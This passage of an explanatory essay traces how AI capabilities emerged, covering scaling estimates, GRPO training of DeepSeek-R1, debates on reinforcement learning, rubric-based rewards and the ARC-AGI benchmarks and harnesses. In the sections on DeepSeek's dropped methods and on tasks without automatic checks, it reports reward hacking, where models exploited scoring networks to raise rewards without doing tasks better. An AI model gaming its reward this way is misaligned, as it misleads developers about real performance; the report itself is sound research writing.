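Gundlach's group then trained both architectures at a range of sizes. Excluding the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss scaled as computing power raised to the −0.093 for transformers and the −0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Undoing four later refinements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, the group estimated that the switch to an early transformer contributed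 a factor of 352, the better balance between model size and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

The estimate extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 arithmetic operations to the 2023 budget of about 10^22. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the fit to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain. The 3,360 figure is therefore very uncertain. The finding that gains grow with scale is more reliable, though it also assumes that the measured trends continue.

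Estimates of the yearly pace are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's view, collects estimates whose ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. One of the author's own papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic argued that this could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three nearly identical figures, two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

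Better data is another explanation for the gains. The Epoch AI post gives it a large role, partly because models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7. They tested only small models, which may benefit most from carefully chosen text, on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

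### The recipe as implementation knowledge

Patel and Han think better recipes mainly made larger amounts of computing power usable. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, or a run becomes too slow to finish, and much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles. An experiment that compares recipes at a scale where all of them work misses most of that benefit, so in their view, small gains from new recipes at small scale don't show that methods matter little.

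The best argument against crediting GPT-3 to scale alone is that it also required knowledge of how to build and train it. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and the MIT group extrapolated that an LSTM would need hundreds of times the computing power to match it at the scale of 2023. To train GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, removed near-duplicate documents, lowered the learning rate for larger models, and divided both individual matrix multiplications and whole layers among processors. None of this specified how to add or translate, but without it the computing power would have been useless or much less effective.

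Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence. The usual model treats capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used in training, so a better method helps equally at every scale. In their alternative, a better method helps only as long as T exceeds A. Once A has caught up with T, a laboratory would gain nothing from a new idea until it had more chips, and after buying enough chips it would need a new idea. In that case, there is no single answer to whether computing power or method produced GPT-3.

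The recipe reliably lowered loss, but it wasn't tied to any chosen ability, and before training nobody could say that it would yield three-digit addition and fail at reversing words. In terms of the four questions, the general idea came early, since people have always learned tasks from a few examples, and GPT-2's developers had described how a text predictor might do the same. LAMBADA dates from 2016 and the transformer from 2017. A training run large enough to make the ability useful came last. Sutskever, who worked on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, divides the history similarly. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

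## Reasoning models: an old goal met by a simple training method

People have wanted machines to reason since at least the Dartmouth proposal, whereas nobody set out to teach GPT-3 three-digit addition. Good tests of reasoning also came before good results. By 2021 researchers had published GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and a program could check the answers to both. They had the goal and the tests, so reasoning is a fairly clear case in which they lacked the method.

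The method that eventually worked is a simple form of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### From prompts to training

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the recent history to 2022, when Wei and colleagues found that a language model solves more arithmetic and logic problems if its prompt leads it to write out intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Writing out the steps helps because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a longer answer gives it more computation. The model can also draw on each step it has already written.

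STaR, another method from 2022, went beyond prompting. A model wrote solutions, and researchers kept the ones that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. STaR already included most of the method later used to train reasoning models.

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). Applying it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written solutions raised the model's accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH.

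OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the earlier GPT-4o solved an average of 12 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem. o1's accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to use a chain of thought, but it published no detailed method and hid the raw chains from users. Other laboratories now knew that the goal was achievable, but they still had to work out how to achieve it.

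DeepSeek published a recipe for training reasoning models in January 2025, along with the weights of its model DeepSeek-R1. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. The most informative part is about R1-Zero, an experimental model that, after pretraining, learned to reason without any human-written solutions.

### How R1-Zero learned

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer. Each training step used 32 questions and went as follows:

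1. The model writes 16 separate answers to each question.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the template.
3. The program compares each reward with the others for the same question.
4. Training changes the weights so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

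A reward that comes from an automatic check like this is a verifiable reward. The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets only −0.26. A rare success therefore counts for much more than a routine one.

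GRPO then adjusts the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σ_i (min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref))]

Here

- E is the average over questions and over the answers sampled for them;
- ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the model that actually wrote it;
- clip keeps ρ_i between 1−ε and 1+ε;
- D_KL measures how far the updated model π_θ has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

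The clip limits how much the model can change in response to one batch. Once a correct answer has become more probable by a factor of 1+ε, raising its probability further doesn't increase the training objective. The penalty had a small weight (β = 0.001), and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This network is usually about as large as the model, and the reward is hard to predict because a long chain of thought may later correct an early mistake. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. With careful tuning, PPO came close to GRPO on MATH, so GRPO's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer computing resources and was easier to run.

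### What the training produced

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy went from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues had not rewarded length or self-correction, so in this respect R1-Zero resembles GPT-3. They had chosen the ability they wanted and how to test for it, but not the behaviors that produced it.

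The model may have seen the exam during pretraining. Guo and colleagues removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but acknowledged that paraphrases could have remained. The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese and was weak outside reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1's training added rounds on example solutions and on general questions. The model scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8 per cent, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 87.6 compared with R1-Zero's 24.7.

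### The methods DeepSeek dropped

Guo and colleagues had also tried two more elaborate methods. One used a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring network, and retraining that network complicated the whole process.

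The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to play Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so Guo and colleagues capped the number, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to judge unfinished answers, and they struggled to train one accurate enough to keep improving the model. They did not claim that either method could not work.

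The outcome only partly fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Sutton would have expected scoring steps to lose, because it builds in a human idea of what a step is. But search was one of the two general methods he recommended.

### Why such a simple recipe came so late

PPO dates from 2017, the tests from 2021 and STaR from 2022. Lack of interest can't explain the delay. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor's introduction to a podcast interview, calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. The introduction is promotional, but it suggests that people wanted the result well before they had it.

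A better explanation is that the pretrained models were too weak. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs some correct answers to reinforce. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group doesn't show which answers to prefer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore filters out any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, R1-Zero's starting average on the AIME, has a 93 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15 per cent if the success rate is 1 per cent, and to under 2 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

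Guo and colleagues' early failures fit this account. They first tried the recipe on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. As their answers got longer, these models began to repeat themselves. Larger models, with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, improved substantially.

But size can't fully explain why the training method worked, because it also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Guo and colleagues chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's answers. The table compares its results on the 2024 AIME with those of two larger models.

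| Starting model | Further training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | ordinary instruction training | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | reinforcement learning | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | none | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | reinforcement learning | 77.9 |

A model's training data probably matters as well as its size. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost fifty times as many as GPT-3, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this text contained much written-out reasoning, and that some web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was trained without human demonstrations after pretraining, but its pretraining data already contained many of them.

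Computing power seems to have mattered mainly for pretraining. The reinforcement learning took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, which would cost roughly $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Many laboratories could have afforded an experiment of that size years earlier. But that figure excludes pretraining, and the experiment would probably have failed without a strong pretrained model.

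Habit may have added to the delay. Developers usually began with human-written examples and then used reinforcement learning to match human preferences. Guo and colleagues suspected that the examples held models back because people often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model needs to learn. They also noted that few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. A researcher who tried this on a small model in 2022 and saw no improvement would have had good reason to stop. The principle was known, but it was hard to know that it would work until someone trained a strong enough model for thousands of steps.

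### Whether the training creates ability or draws it out

If a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn, perhaps reinforcement learning only makes it do more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

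An example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 5 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one still solves only the first.

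Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so the pattern was not due to the choice of GRPO.

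Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had written at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they examined. The original models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

They found an exception: a small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its original version at every number of attempts. Imitating a stronger model can apparently add ability where practice alone does not.

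These experiments used mathematics models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model past its original limits. Part of their argument was that the original models already assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, but they measured this on only two AIME problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues in reply that training mainly makes the reasoning correct, not just the final answer. Pass@k checks only the answer, so it counts a right number reached by a faulty argument as a success and can miss this improvement. This matters less for programming, where Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern.

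*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A notable fraction became solvable during training, though the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The result is evidence against a fixed limit, but 256 failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 60 per cent of the time, so some problems would appear to become solvable even without training.

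*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities may also come from combining old ones. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently. It completes the whole solution only 0.6 per cent of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, it completes the solution 60 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step before the practice, but it almost never produced the full solution.

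Later findings partly support both sides. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the model's internal representations hardly change during this training, which mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning from hard problems can enable the model to solve more problems, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that training changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that pretrained models already backtrack and check their work, and that whether training adds new abilities is still debated.

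Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. A model solves more problems when it gets more attempts, so there is no sharp boundary around what it can do. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. If capability is judged by performance, then going from one success in twenty attempts to nine in ten is a real gain, especially for a user who can't check twenty answers.

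The dispute affects what a laboratory should do next. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has from pretraining, progress in reasoning requires better pretrained models or stronger teachers to imitate. If it can build new abilities, a laboratory can get further by choosing problems of the right difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the second view, but accepts that ordinary training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. It proposes adding outside structure until the rewards become informative. On either view, researchers had lacked a way to produce reliable reasoning, and they did not need a better description of it first.

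### Tasks without an automatic check

The method depends on a reliable reward. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a researcher named Jordan contrasts mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, with the subjective preferences that developers previously used as rewards. Even within mathematics, Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training data because proofs were hard to check.

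For general questions, DeepSeek trained a separate network to predict which of two answers was better, and used its scores as rewards. As training continued, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Guo and colleagues therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage. They said that scaling up the method for tasks such as writing remained an open challenge.

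The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* described it in almost the same words for creative writing and brainstorming. A common approach is to write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have a language model judge each answer against it. A rubric for medical advice might give one point for identifying the likely cause and another for explaining when to see a doctor. The total is the reward.

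Rubrics have brought some gains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which automatic checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended ones, worked better than either method alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial on following complicated instructions. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained and tested on 402 prompts, each with an average of about seven criteria written by experts. Its average score on the 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because the same 81 prompts were also used to choose which version of the model to report. The score on the training prompts rose until the third pass through the data and then declined. The gain on the test prompts is very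 modest compared with R1-Zero's on the AIME.

The judges can be unreliable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which a single model's verdict depended on the order and length of the answers and varied by chance between runs, and it proposes combining several judges. But even a perfectly consistent judge would only apply the criteria it was given. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) points out that rubric methods depend on the quality of those criteria, and tries to improve them before training begins.

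For these tasks, implementation is no longer the only difficulty. A developer can train a model on a mathematics problem with only the right answer, but to write a rubric for essays, someone has to say what makes an essay good. If a model trained with that rubric scores well but still writes badly, the fault may lie in the judge or in the rubric.

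## ARC-AGI: a capability defined by a test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the field of AI shared the rubric writer's problem, because it was trying to build intelligence without a good account of what intelligence is. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) observed that researchers still compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet thought this a poor measure of intelligence because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task through built-in knowledge or training data. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

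Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence and a test based on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), which has had two successors. He published both the definition and the test years before any machine did well, so it is unusually easy to date when the ability was described and when machines began to do well on the test.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which means how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills. In slightly simplified form, his measure is

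I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · GD / (P + E)]

where

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω is a weight for how much the task matters;
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training examples leave unexplained;
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system had before it started;
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant information it received while learning.

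Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the first and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the second. The first therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

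Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like universal intelligence, they can't be computed exactly. ARC-AGI-1 is a practical substitute. Its puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and every solver gets the same few examples. If priors and experience are roughly equal for everyone, the number of puzzles solved should reflect the rest of the formula.

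### One puzzle worked through

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, and then apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0    2 2 2     0 0 0    0 0 3     0 3 0
0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 3 →  0 0 3     0 0 0 →  ?
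0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 3     2 0 0
```

After the first example, the rule could be "fill the top row" or "fill the row of the coloured cell". Neither fits the second example, where the coloured cell fills its column. A person will probably guess that colour 2 fills its row and colour 3 fills its column. A rule based on position fits both examples just as well, with a cell in the top row filling its row and a lower cell filling its column. Prior knowledge makes the rule about colour seem more natural.

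In the test grid, the middle column becomes 3s and the bottom row becomes 2s. They cross in one cell, and neither example shows which colour that cell should be. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system for the second version of ARC-AGI, explains that solvers get two attempts because some tasks are ambiguous.

### From 20 to 98 per cent on the first version

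LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested 1,729 people on ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. On average, they solved 76 per cent of the public training puzzles and 64 per cent of the harder public evaluation puzzles, though almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

Machines did far worse for five years. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up an organisation called ARC Prize in 2024 to run a competition on the test. According to ARC Prize, the best score began at 20 per cent and had reached only 34 per cent when the prize opened. Larger language models made little difference. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent and GPT-4o about 5 per cent. The Decoder reported Chollet's explanation that such models memorise millions of patterns from human data and fail when a problem contains anything new.

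In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the hidden set of 100 puzzles, at a cost first estimated at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but used puzzles that were harder to solve by brute force. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Reasoning models scored in the low single digits at first, and their scores rose over about a year.

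| Date | System | Version | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | 1 | 75.7 | about $20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 98 | $0.52 |
| 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 2 | 24.0 | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 54 | about $30 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 77 | $0.96 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 84.6 | $13.62 |

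The contest score cannot be compared directly with the others because entrants had a small computing budget and were tested on a different hidden set. Costs vary more than scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What solved the grids

In the early years the best systems searched for programs. A designer wrote a set of small operations, such as "fill a row" or "select cells of one colour", and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced every example. The number of combinations limited this approach, since 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four.

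A reasoning model proposes far fewer candidates, and better ones. It can also check each one, because the examples provide an automatic test like the ones used to train such models. On the puzzle above, a model might first write a program that fills the row of every coloured cell. The program gets the first example right and the second wrong, and the model uses the error to write a better version. This cycle of proposing, checking and revising is called a refinement loop. ARC Prize (2025) expected the open-source refinement loops developed for its contest to push AI reasoning further in 2026, though it said that general intelligence still needed new ideas.

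The Tiny Recursive Model applies refinement inside a network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the model, won the contest's first prize for a paper. The model holds a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. Its reported scores were 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 per cent.

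The network learned only from grid puzzles and cannot do anything else, so a system evidently does not need to be general to score 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which is meant to test general intelligence. Chollet's formula accounts for this by counting training on thousands of similar puzzles as experience, which the percentage score leaves out.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, with no explanation of the rules, the objects or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's report on the previous year's contest,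 called the switch to games the first major change of format since 2019.

Scores depend on both success and the number of actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level without exceeding that level's median. This scoring rewards learning from little experience, so it is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct grids is.

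ARC Prize (2026) announced the launch of ARC-AGI-3 with a human score of 100 per cent and a best AI score of 0.26 per cent. The April revision of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the best launch score as 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The human score is a reference point, not an average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

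In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

### Why one model has two scores

The difference is in the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of dropping the oldest part.

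OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again on every move. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

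Astra's results on the hidden games show how large the effect is. The costs are for the whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, Astra did better with private reasoning switched off than with a little of it. One possible reason is that, with it off, Astra had to put whatever it worked out into its visible notes, which the harness kept. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 without saying that the scores came from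 different harnesses.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and uses that harness to compare companies fairly. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, as people do. The result with the adapter is better evidence of when the ability existed, because it shows that Astra could learn the games once it had access to its earlier reasoning. The Standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes.

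TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first to score 100 per cent, and that ARC Prize had confirmed it. The article does not name the harness, but if it was the adapter, the score rose by a tenth of a point.

### How the models played

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, followed by a plan such as extending one part to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. Other models did this too, but less precisely. When researchers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and one for predicting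 patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

Zeng and colleagues had required this behaviour two months earlier. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and plan with it. They reported a score of 95 per cent on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol; the same model had scored 13 per cent on the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified the result. Schema also used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 per cent and kept the better score, which inflates the total somewhat. The gap is too large for these reruns to explain much of it, which suggests that Sol already had most of the component skills.

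### Whether the definition guided the research

ARC Prize says that earlier versions of ARC-AGI predicted and tracked major breakthroughs, including reasoning models. There is some evidence that the test also influenced research directly. In 2024 ARC Prize knew of at least eight attempts on the test by organisations with more than $1 million in funding. The program searches, the Tiny Recursive Model and Schema were all built to solve these particular puzzles or games.

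General progress in AI produced most of the record scores on ARC-AGI. OpenAI's o3 came out of the company's work on mathematics and code. Its training data included part of ARC's public training set, but nobody built the model around Chollet's definition of intelligence. The same seems to be true of Gemini and Astra. Poetiq's system combines a general model with a refinement loop designed for the puzzles.

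The dates support the view that implementation was the obstacle. Chollet described the ability and published a test for it in 2019, but a working method didn't arrive until 2024. For five years, knowing which puzzles to solve was not enough, even with a prize on offer. The test was probably most useful for showing that language models could grow enormously without getting much better at unfamiliar problems, while most benchmarks showed steady improvement. The methods that worked all adapt to the problem in front of them, by reasoning, search or extra training, which is roughly what Chollet had said was missing.

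### What each version left out

The history also supports a less flattering account, in which machines solved each version and its designers then realized they had wanted to test something else. o3 solved most of ARC-AGI-1 by spending heavily on each puzzle, so the designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder to solve that way. ARC-AGI-3 then added exploration, memory and discovering goals. After Astra's results, ARC Prize began considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

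Some of these gaps were in the test but not in Chollet's 2019 definition. His formula penalised heavy use of experience from the start, whereas ARC-AGI-1 counted only correct answers. But the definition did not clearly require a system to set its own goals, which ARC-AGI-3 tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, notes that measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills does not show whether it can set its own goals. A system that only ever did what it was told could therefore have satisfied the definition.

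Perception was another hidden requirement of the test. Mikel Bober-Irizar, a machine learning researcher, reported in December 2024 that language models did much worse on puzzles with larger grids, while size made little difference to people. Enlarging a puzzle lowers the models' scores even though its rule stays the same. A model usually reads a grid as text, one row after another, so vertically adjacent cells are three places apart in a grid 3 cells wide and thirty places apart in a grid 30 cells wide. In the wider grid, a vertical line that a person sees at a glance is scattered among hundreds of numbers. Some failures that seemed to come from not finding the rule probably came from misreading the grid, and some of the later progress may have come from better reading.

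A correct answer can also be misleading, because Chollet's definition concerns skills and a single correct grid is weak evidence of a skill. *PotARCin* (2026) revisits ARC-AGI-1, which models have almost mastered, to examine whether a system that solves a puzzle has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

### Where Chollet and his critics stand

ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency condition in these games, by ARC Prize's own measure. On the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models, which play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand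 it.

However, counting actions leaves out much of what Chollet's formula includes. It measures experience within a game but ignores everything the model learned beforehand. The games are supposed to make that knowledge useless, but nobody can be sure they do, since developers can practise on the public games and invent thousands more. Counting actions also ignores energy use. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, while Astra's runs cost tens of thousands of dollars.

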